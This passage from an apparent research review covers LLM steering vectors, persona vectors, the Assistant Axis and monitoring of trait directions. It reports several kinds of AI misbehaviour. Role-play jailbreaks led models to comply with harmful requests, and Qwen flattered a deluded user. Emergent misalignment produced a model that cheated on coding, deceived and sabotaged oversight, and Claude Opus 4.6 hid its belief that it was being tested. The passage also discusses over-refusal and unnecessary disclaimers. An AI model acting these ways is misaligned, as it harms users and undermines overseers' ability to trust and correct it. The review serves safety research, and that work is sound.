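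The researchers steered Llama with only one joint direction, for introverted thinking and extraverted intuition, and both scores changed together. They did not report the other six functions in this test or compare the joint vector with the sum of the two single vectors, so the test provides no evidence about side effects.

### Comparison with people

Some side effects are not errors, because the Big Five traits also correlate in people. Blas and colleagues checked whether the side effects of their mean-difference vectors had the signs that the two-factor "Big Two" model predicts. They steered each trait in 13 models at ten strengths and scored all five traits on situational tests.

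A pair of traits matched only if the predicted sign appeared whichever of the two they steered, and in both directions:

| Pair | Predicted relation | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Positive | 10 of 13 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Negative | 9 of 13 |
| Extraversion and openness | Positive | 4 of 13 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Negative | 1 of 13 |

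In total, 24 of 52 cases matched (46%), and no model matched on all four pairs. The 52 cases include a few without a usable result. A match usually required four correct signs, so if the signs were random and independent, only about 6% of cases would match. The models therefore follow the human pattern to some extent, mostly for agreeableness.

The vectors of Bhandari and colleagues fit the two-factor model better, since their cosines have the predicted sign for all four pairs. Extraversion and openness have the largest cosine, yet their steering effects matched in only four of the models that Blas and colleagues tested. The two studies used different texts and models, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the mismatch is another reason not to predict side effects from cosines. The two-factor model also doesn't explain why the neuroticism vector opposes extraversion and openness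 about as strongly as it opposes conscientiousness. The shared desirability component fits that pattern better.

Blas and colleagues also report a "leakage" score for each model, such as 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and 0.7 for Gemma-3-12B, which they describe as how much the other traits move per unit of steering. But their formula averages correlations, which measure how consistently two scores change together, not how far they move. They also kept only trends for which a straight line explained at least 75% of the variation. Any two such trends must have a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value, even if one trait barely changes.

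The size of the side effects in Llama is harder to reconcile with human personality. If two traits vary equally across people, a one-point difference in one goes with an average difference of at most one point in the other, and much less for traits that factor analysis can separate. Llama's openness vector changed neuroticism by 1.1 points for every point of openness. Unless the judge caused most of this, the two traits are much more strongly connected in the model than in people.

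Steering is also a different kind of evidence from a correlation between people. Even if organised people tend to be calmer, someone who becomes more organised may not become calmer. A closer comparison would check whether traits correlate across many simulated characters as they do across people, using questionnaire scores such as those Frising and Balcells collected for 406 characters.

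## Tracking traits during conversations and training

Researchers can use a trait direction to monitor a model without steering it. They project the model's activations onto the direction and track the result across the turns of a conversation or the checkpoints saved during training. Each measurement takes only one dot product, so the monitoring can run continuously. Most of the evidence concerns directions for characters and harmful traits, not the Big Five.

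### Persona vectors

Much of this work is based on the method of Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in July 2025. In the version that Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, one set of prompts encourages a trait and another discourages it. The model answers both sets, and an LLM judge discards answers that are incoherent or don't fit the intended behaviour. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, after averaging the activations for each answer over its tokens.

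The procedure works only if the model shows the trait when prompted. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a case where the procedure failed to produce a direction, and a persona vector from a related, fine-tuned version of the model was used instead.

### The Assistant Axis

Chat models normally answer as a helpful assistant, a character that developers train into them after pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) measures how far a model has moved from that character. The researchers collected activations for 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, oracle and ghost, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

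For each role, the researchers collected 1,200 answers by combining five system prompts with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. An LLM judge sorted the answers into full role-play, partial role-play and no role-play. The researchers averaged the activations over the answer tokens, separately for full and partial role-play, and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers. That left between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. They also collected 1,200 answers in which the model behaved normally. Most of these also followed a system prompt, so the comparison does not simply contrast answers with and without one.

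PCA on the role vectors gave a leading axis with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles had nearly the same positions on it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Later axes were less similar across models. The model's normal answers lay 3% of the axis's range from the consultant end. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the leading axis ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. This axis resembles the desirability component that the Big Five vectors of Bhandari and colleagues share.

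The researchers used a mean difference for their measurements instead of the PCA axis. They subtracted the average of the full role-play vectors from the average vector for normal answers and called the result the Assistant Axis. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the leading PCA axis was above 0.71. They recommend the mean difference for other models, where the leading PCA axis might capture a different distinction.

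They also added the axis to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which have had no assistant training, and had them complete sentences such as "I would describe myself as". Both models mentioned agreeable traits more often, but Gemma mentioned extraverted and neurotic traits less often, and Llama traits related to openness. A change in the Assistant reading may therefore involve several Big Five traits at once, in a mixture that depends on the model.

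### Which conversations move the reading

To study longer conversations, the researchers had another language model play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. At each turn, they averaged the model's activations over its answer and projected the average onto the Assistant Axis.

The reading stayed within the Assistant's usual range in coding and writing conversations but fell much lower in therapy-like and philosophical ones. The pattern was the same in all three models, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. The coding conversations serve as a control, showing that the reading doesn't fall just because a conversation gets longer.

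The reading depended mostly on the user's latest message, although the researchers' term for the fall, "persona drift", suggests a gradual slide. In a regression, embeddings of that message explained 53–77% of the variance in the reading of the next answer, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous answer. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own workings or describe its experiences lowered the reading. Bounded tasks, technical questions and requests for practical instructions kept it high.

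The reading can also return to normal during a conversation. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker involved in insider trading, and its reading started far from the Assistant end but recovered after several ordinary how-to questions. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests, but it then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

A falling curve may mainly reflect that the user's messages are becoming more emotional or philosophical. Sending the same message with and without the earlier conversation would show how much the history contributes. Some low readings are harmless. For example, asking for rougher, more ironic writing lowers the reading, but the model is then adopting the voice the user requested.

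### Low readings and harmful replies

The same researchers tested whether a low reading makes harmful replies more likely. They created 2,750 opening turns by combining the 275 role prompts with ten unrelated questions. They recorded the reading for each opening, then followed that opening with each of 440 harmful requests, such as one about ransomware attacks.

The reading had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the share of harmful replies, so it accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variance between openings. Openings with high readings, near the Assistant end, very rarely led to harmful replies. When the reading was low, the outcome depended on the role. For example, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

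Each of these shares is an average over 440 requests, which removes most of the randomness in individual replies. The reading would therefore predict a single reply less well. The openings also contained explicit role prompts, so someone who read that the model was playing a demon could have predicted trouble without looking at its activations.

### Limiting the projection

The researchers then tried to prevent low readings with activation capping. If v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest permitted reading, capping changes the activation h to

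h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Capping leaves an activation unchanged if its reading is above τ and otherwise moves it along v until its reading equals τ. With the earlier direction v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and τ = 2, the activation (1, 2, 3) has a reading of 3 and doesn't change. The activation (2, 5, −1) has a reading of 0.4, so capping adds 1.6v and gives (2.96, 5, 0.28), which has a reading of 2.

Capping was useful only when applied to several layers at once. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, these settings reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Anthropic, some of whose staff took part in the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still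 leave success rates of about 26% to 35%.

Performance did not fall overall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved individual scores. But the researchers chose the layers and the threshold using the same jailbreaks and ability tests, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

The researchers set the capping threshold, τ, at about the average reading of the model's normal answers. If those readings are spread evenly around their average, capping would change about half of all normal answers, though many of the changes would be small. Anthropic, however, describes capping as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour unchanged.

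The researchers also replayed a few conversations with the same user messages and capping switched on. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were awakening an AI's mind. Without capping, Qwen's reply called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, its replies expressed appropriate doubt and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, capped Llama detected signs of serious emotional distress that the uncapped model had missed. The replays are causal evidence that the direction affects the models' behaviour, but they cover only a few selected cases.

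### When the model plays the user

Developers often test AI agents on simulated users, but these tend to be too cooperative and rarely give up in frustration. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates the user's role from the assistant's.

Researchers had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each of 720 real dialogues twice, once from each side, and used the mean difference in activations at the first token of the reflection as a direction. They then projected the activations of unsteered simulators onto this direction in 3,150 tutoring conversations. An LLM judge scored how closely each simulated student resembled the real one.

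| Similarity to the real student | Correlation with reading | After controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Interaction style | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The reading mostly reflects how the simulator writes, and much less whether it behaves like a confused student. The conversations also came from seven different prompts, and some of the correlation could arise because certain prompts raise both the reading and the similarity. If so, the reading would be less useful for comparing conversations under a single prompt.

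A higher reading does not always mean more realistic behavior. Steering along the direction raised the simulated students' overall similarity to real students only from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5. At the strongest setting, the simulated students expressed doubt in 57% of their messages, compared with 39% without steering and 34% for real students.

In a separate set of 100 longer conversations, the reading fell as the turns went on, so the simulators became less user-like. In the other study, assistants became less assistant-like, so both models moved away from their starting roles. *The Assistant Axis* cites earlier work finding that models lose a persona set by the system prompt as their attention to that prompt declines. This could explain the change in the simulators, but the assistants had no system prompt.

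The decline in the simulators also lacks a control like the coding conversations. Real users may also write differently after twenty messages, and running their messages through the same model would show whether their readings fall too.

### Following traits through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that if fine-tuning adds the same vector αv to every activation, it is equivalent to steering and would shift every reading along v. The paper also credits Chen and colleagues with showing that persona vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning causes.

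Perin and colleagues turned persona vectors into permanent changes to a model's weights without training. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the judge's score for evil from 0 to 63 out of 100, while ordinary steering reached 14 at the same minimum level of coherence. Changing the weights along a trait direction can therefore produce the trait, but real fine-tuning may also change many other things.

The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoder features, rather than mean-difference directions, to look for the internal changes behind it.

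They first measured how much fine-tuning changed the average activation of each of 2.1 million features as the models answered 44 test prompts. They then steered with the 1,000 features that had increased the most and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

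The change in this feature separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This result is less impressive because the researchers had picked the feature partly for its increase in nine of those misaligned models. Wang and colleagues also trained models on 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad ones. Misalignment first appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code, but the feature was already clearly more active at 5%.

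They suggest that the feature could give an early warning, where "early" means at a low share of bad data, not at an early point in training. The models with 5% bad data had finished training and scored 0% for misalignment, so either the rise in the feature was a false alarm or the test missed a real change. Some evidence suggests the test missed a real change. The feature also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main test but was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight in other tests.

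*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar changes in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

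A direction found by comparing a model before and after it becomes misaligned might reflect the misalignment without having helped cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by finding a set of persona directions before any misaligned version of the model exists. This design is stronger because the directions can't have been fitted to the outcome. The paper also compares the directions' effects with those of equally large random sets.

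### Whether the direction itself moves

Training can change the trait direction as well as the activations. Suppose a trait lies along (1, 0) at first and along (0.8, 0.6) after more training. An activation that expresses the trait with strength 5 is then (4, 3), and its reading on the old direction is 4, a fifth lower than before although the trait is just as strong.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked persona vectors for four traits across successive stages of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. The vectors formed early and kept changing until near the end. Even the early ones could steer the finished chat model. A direction can therefore remain useful long after it is extracted, but successful steering doesn't show that its readings stay on the same scale as the model trains.

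Fine-tuning can also shift readings for reasons unrelated to the trait, as the shift shared by Hunter and colleagues' models suggests. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recommends tracking its measures of personas throughout training and comparing them with the same measures from a matched harmless training run. If a reading rises equally in both runs, the increase probably comes from fine-tuning in general.

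### What would show that a reading predicts behaviour

A drifting projection shows that the model's activations have changed along one direction. To show that this drift predicts behaviour, researchers would need to fix the direction, layer and alarm threshold in advance, then test whether they predict what the model does later in new conversations or training runs. Many of the readings in conversations are averaged over a finished answer, when an LLM judge could read the answer itself.

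False alarms matter because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 turns harmful, and that an alarm goes off in 90% of these but also in 5% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 conversations, it would go off in 90 of the 100 harmful ones and in 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the conversations it flagged would be harmful. A developer can't tell from a correlation of 0.5 whether an alarm would do better or worse than this.

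The projection should also predict the outcome better than a judge that reads the same conversation as text, or improve the judge's predictions when the two are combined. For fine-tuning, the comparison should include a judge that reads the training data, since even a 5% share of bad answers in 6,000 examples gives it 300 to find. If the judge predicts the outcome equally well, the projection may still be worth using because it takes less compute. It would be most useful when the activations are unusual but the text looks normal.

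### Monitors in production

That last case has become more pressing. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read only text could therefore miss more.

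Anthropic's interpretability team has had more success with tools that translate activations into text than with fully explaining how its models work. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

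*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that, unlike a trait direction, turns activations into written descriptions. One language model describes an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

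A trait direction measures one quality that a researcher chose in advance, so an extraversion direction would not reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. A written description of the model's activations can mention something nobody thought to look for. But these descriptions are optimized for reconstructing the activations, not for accuracy, so they can sound plausible and still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods.

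## Do the directions carry over to new tasks, and are they unique?

Researchers usually compute a trait vector from one kind of text and test it on something similar. If a vector represents extraversion in general, it should also make the model's emails and summaries more extraverted. Calling it "the extraversion direction" also implies that a very different vector would not have the same effect.

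### From short questions to summaries and emails

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested transfer to new tasks with 36 writing preferences, such as bullet points, rhymes, sarcasm and a formal tone. None of these is a Big Five trait, but they applied the persona-vector method to Qwen2.5-7B's and Llama-3.1-8B's answers to short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee.

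For each vector, the researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping coherence at 75 or more out of 100. Even on short questions, some vectors had little effect or garbled the text. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone were among the ten preferences that steering worked best on in both models. Rhymes, screenplays and tweets were among the ten worst. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for qualities that affect the whole text. A rhyme matters mainly at the end of a line, but steering applies the vector equally at every token.

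They then used the same vectors in 125 summarisation tasks and 100 email tasks. Many scores changed substantially, and scores fell for more preferences in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly in both models, while the tweet vector scored much higher than before. Summaries are already short, so they may look more like tweets even without the vector.

The judge also changed between the two settings. GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. The researchers had also tuned each vector on the short questions, which favours that setting. Retuning on emails and using one judge throughout would show how much of the loss comes from the vectors themselves.

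They also added two vectors at once and scored the answers to short questions. The table shows the average change in trait score compared with steering one trait alone, and the resulting coherence:

| Method | Qwen: change | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed, then summed | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Each vector at its own layer | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
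| Average of tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Averaging causes some of the loss, because the average of two vectors contains only half of each. In the unit-vector methods, α was twice the typical length of the original vectors, so each vector had a strength of about 1 when two were combined and about 0.5 when four were. This probably explains why coherence rose with the number of vectors in these methods. The first two methods in the table keep both vectors at full strength, but they also lost 16 to 29 points and produced much less coherent text. With four vectors on the summaries and emails, most methods scored zero or below.

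### Which of 50 behaviours steer well

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours in five categories, including the Big Five. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 with mean-difference vectors and compared the results with a prompt that told the same model whom to play. A GPT-4.1 judge gave these average trait scores out of 100:

| Category | Example | Steering | Prompt |
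|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results varied widely in the fifth category, style and formatting. Steering worked for double spacing but often failed for capital letters. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change how a model tends to speak but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life.

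The high score for personality calls for some caution. Across all behaviours, steering reduced relevance to 44 out of 100 and coherence to 49, while the two prompted models scored 79 and 82 for relevance and about 88 for coherence. The paper also warns that its judge may prefer caricatures to subtle, realistic portrayals. In its test of different steering strengths, personality traits peaked lower than archetypes and style cues, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The result for public figures is more secure because they did worst in both parts of the study.

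The paper also tests whether the separation between a vector's positive and negative examples predicts its success. The correlation across the 50 behaviours was −0.05, although with so few data points the true correlation could be as high as about 0.24. The paper describes the separation both as a distance between activations and as a difference in judged trait scores, so it is unclear which of these failed to predict success.

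*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, a later study of 53 traits in two open models, found that steering mainly strengthened exaggerated and undesirable styles. Traits that the models showed by default had little room to increase. How well a vector works therefore depends partly on how strongly the model shows the trait before steering, as it did when Bhandari and colleagues steered agreeableness.

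### The argument that steering vectors are not unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors have the same effect on a model's output, so successful steering can't single out one of them. Their argument concerns logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token. If one adds αv to an activation and α is small, then

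new logits ≈ old logits + αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix of how much each logit changes per unit of change in each number of the activation. Now suppose that some vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v + v₀ steers the model exactly as v does. The same is true after adding any multiple of v₀, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers and the output depends only on their sum. Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2) raises the sum by 1, so all three vectors have the same effect on the output, even though the first two are at right angles and the last two have a cosine similarity of −0.55.

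The proof assumes that the later layers are smooth enough for the approximation, that the prompts are varied enough to reveal differences in the trait, and that steering has some effect on the output. It also requires at least one direction that has no effect on the output, which these assumptions don't guarantee. A model has many more possible tokens than numbers in an activation, so every direction may change the logits at least slightly. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that most directions have very little effect on a model's output, but if the effect isn't zero, the vectors are only approximately equivalent.

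A more serious problem is that J depends on the prompt. If the output depends on the sum of the two numbers for one prompt and on their difference for another, adding the vector (1, −1) leaves the first output unchanged but changes the second by 2. Only the zero vector leaves both unchanged. The proof assumes that the model ignores the same directions for every prompt. Shafran and Geva found that the influential part of activation space varies with context, so this assumption may fail in real models.

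### The experiments on five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They computed each mean difference from 50 pairs of prompts and scored the steered text with automatic classifiers. They compared vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their spread, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

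Adding a random perpendicular direction to the steering vector v gave an average d of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But the random direction had length 1, while v, which the paper defines as a plain mean difference, can be much longer. If v had length 10, the new vector would have a cosine of 0.995 with v, so we would expect a similar result.

Comparing the mean difference with the leading PCA axis is a more interesting test. Their cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d stayed below 0.27 for all ten combinations of trait and model. However, two vectors with no effect would also give a small d, and the published tables don't compare steered with unsteered scores. The sign of a PCA axis is arbitrary, so if these axes had strong effects, about half of them should have pushed the trait the wrong way. None visibly did, which suggests the effects were weak, unless the researchers chose the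 signs to match the mean difference.

In another test that included new topics and genres, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. The paper attributes this to greater variance in the classifier's scores. But Cohen's d divides by the spread, so greater variance should make it smaller. Agreeableness is the only Big Five trait in the study, and the two supposedly equivalent vectors differed considerably on it.

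The logits are also evidence against equivalence. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as v changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as steering with v had, so the addition clearly affected the output. The paper emphasises that replacing v with a random vector of equal length changed the logits even more, with the first change 0.47 to 0.73 times as large as the second. Simple geometry would give a ratio of about 0.71, because two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart. All five ratios in Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73.

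Finally, the researchers estimated that activations vary along only about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. But they used 200 prompts, and 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of the space would have shown no variation in any model. They acknowledge that they did not show that the directions without variation are the ones that don't affect the output.

### What this means for "the extraversion direction"

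Making a model more extraverted with a vector does not show that the model itself represents extraversion along that vector, because a different vector might have worked as well. This modest version of the argument holds even though the experiments are weak.

An extraversion vector computed as a mean difference is still unique for a given set of texts, layer and choice of tokens. Adding another direction v₀ to this vector v might leave the model's output unchanged, but the mean activations for the extraverted and introverted texts would still differ by v. A researcher with access to the activations can check this. The paper assumes such access, but its formal definition of equivalence compares only outputs.

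Vectors with the same steering effect can also give very different results as probes. In the two-number example, (1, 0) and (3, −2) change the output equally, but as probes they give 2 and −4 for the activation (2, 5). Monitoring a trait therefore requires a particular direction, even though many directions may work for steering.

It is more accurate to call a vector "an extraversion steering vector" and to say which texts and activations it came from, since both affect how well it steers.

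### Questionnaires and behaviour

Claims about a trait direction also depend on how researchers measure the trait. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared the questionnaire answers of 12 chat models with their behaviour in tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% had the sign expected from human studies, which is close to chance.

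Prompting a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but hardly changed how often it gave in to a user's conflicting opinion (sycophancy). In a regression predicting whether a run used this prompt, the coefficient was 3.95 for self-rated agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy.

The Big Five may poorly predict behaviour on such tasks, since its correlations with specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20 even in people. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, 2026) therefore also asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as how carefully they would turn over cards in a gambling game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. The best Big Five correlations on these tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. Only 3 of 88 Big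 Five correlations were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those had the wrong sign.

When models were asked about their intentions in one conversation and tested in another, their answers were still linked to their behaviour on some tasks, but no longer to sycophancy. This suggests that a model may sometimes act consistently with its answers because they are still in the prompt.

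Both results come from unsteered models. In the second study, the differences within each model came mainly from varying the temperature (the randomness of the output), the random seed and the wording of the system prompt. These variations may barely change a trait, whereas steering can change a trait score by several points, so its effects on behaviour could be easier to detect.

Human questionnaires might also contain the wrong questions for models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. The models' self-ratings formed five consistent factors, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' answers was only 0.09. For example, Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded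 than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Human ratings agreed much better with those of LLM judges, at 0.51.

Among steered models, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found a particularly large gap between open-ended answers and self-reports. One set of emotion vectors, added at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, produced the intended emotion in 72.7% of open-ended answers but only 1.7% of multiple-choice self-reports. Fine-tuning for extraversion, by contrast, affected the questionnaire strongly and situational answers and writing style less. In Blas and colleagues' study, vectors that differed greatly on situational tests produced nearly the same questionnaire scores.

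### Whether judges reward style

A judge that associates extraversion with exclamation marks might give a high score to text that is merely excitable. Contreras offers some evidence on how far surface features influence LLM judges. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Ratings of responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, barely correlated with exclamation marks (0.05 for the judges and 0.06 for people).

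Exclamation marks may matter more for extraversion, where they can be a sign of the trait. One could remove them and any emojis from the steered answers and have the judge score the text again. If most of the steering effect disappeared, the vector would mainly have changed punctuation and emojis.

Responsiveness also shows why agreement between a questionnaire and an LLM judge isn't enough. The models' self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not remove the correlation with the judges' ratings. The difference between the two correlations is suggestive at best, because only 25 models were tested.

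Human ratings of steered text are still rare. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people. They steered a Llama 3 8B variant towards six emotions with mean-difference vectors, and participants rated each emotion from 0 to 7. These are the average ratings without steering and at the highest strength:

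| Emotion | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

People therefore noticed the intended change for five of the six emotions. An automatic classifier showed an even stronger trend for some of them, but it largely missed anger and registered disgust instead. Its probabilities for the emotions must add up to 1, so when one rises, the others fall. A classifier of this kind can't show that a text has become both angrier and more disgusted, which makes it unsuitable for measuring side effects.

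LLM judges seem more reliable for ranking methods than for measuring the size of an effect. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), 23 people rated 296 responses, and their ratings put five methods, including no steering, in the same order as the LLM judge did. The top method scored 1.01 out of 2 with both, but the runner-up scored 0.50 with one and 0.66 with the other. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found the same pattern in a small human check, and Izawa and colleagues also report that their judge agreed with people. None of these checks covers steered Big Five traits, so it remains uncertain how well judges measure them.

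### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering compared

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared three ways to change the Big Five traits in Gemma-2-2B: example answers in the prompt, fine-tuning and mean-difference steering. A classifier measured the change in each trait on a scale from 0 to 1. The table also shows the change in accuracy on MMLU, in percentage points:

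| Trait | Prompt: trait / MMLU | Fine-tuning: trait / MMLU | Steering: trait / MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +0.91 / −6 | +0.78 / 0 | +0.64 / −14 |
| Agreeableness | +0.50 / −7 | +0.97 / −13 | +0.44 / −45 |
| Neuroticism | +0.97 / −8 | +0.95 / −15 | +0.50 / −25 |
| Openness | +0.24 / −7 | +0.21 / −9 | +0.10 / −3 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.81 / −7 | +0.78 / +1 | +0.29 / −43 |

In Handa and colleagues' study, steering had the weakest effect on every trait and caused by far the largest average loss of accuracy, although they call it competitive. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a drop of 45 points would leave a model below chance unless it had started at 70% or more. A model this small normally starts well below that, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. In Bhandari and colleagues' study, steering lowered accuracy by at most a few points, which suggests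 that Handa and colleagues' vectors were too strong or were applied at unsuitable layers.

The comparison isn't quite equal either. The researchers tried steering at only four layers, evaluated each condition once and did not match the methods on fluency. They also tested prompting and fine-tuning in Llama-3-8B, where both worked with almost no loss on MMLU, but they give no steering results for that model. The classifier came from the same earlier project as the fine-tuning data, so it may give higher scores to text that imitates that dataset. Fine-tuning could also make the models use emojis. Handa and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned the abstract trait, but it could equally have learned only a writing style.

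### Control without a unique or human-like trait

Supporters of steering can accept many of these criticisms. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the limitation as "representational, not functional", since a vector can be useful even if others work equally well. For example, a company that wants warmer customer-service replies needs customers to find them warmer and the information to remain correct, but it can do without a unique warmth direction or proof that the model has a personality like a person's.

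The main practical argument for steering vectors is fine control. Diallo and colleagues point out that a single number sets the intensity, and that a vector can capture a style from a collection of texts even when nobody can describe it well in a prompt. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that words such as "slightly" or "intensely" in a prompt gave only limited control over emotion, while a vector's effect rose steadily with its strength. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) adds that developers can switch steering on or off without retraining, and that users may prefer a subtle change to the strongest possible one.

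Despite these advantages, people still have to test a vector in the task where they will use it, and check for unrelated changes in behaviour. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering Llama-3.1-8B towards joy made it refuse fewer harmful requests, and they recommend a separate safety evaluation after any change in steering.
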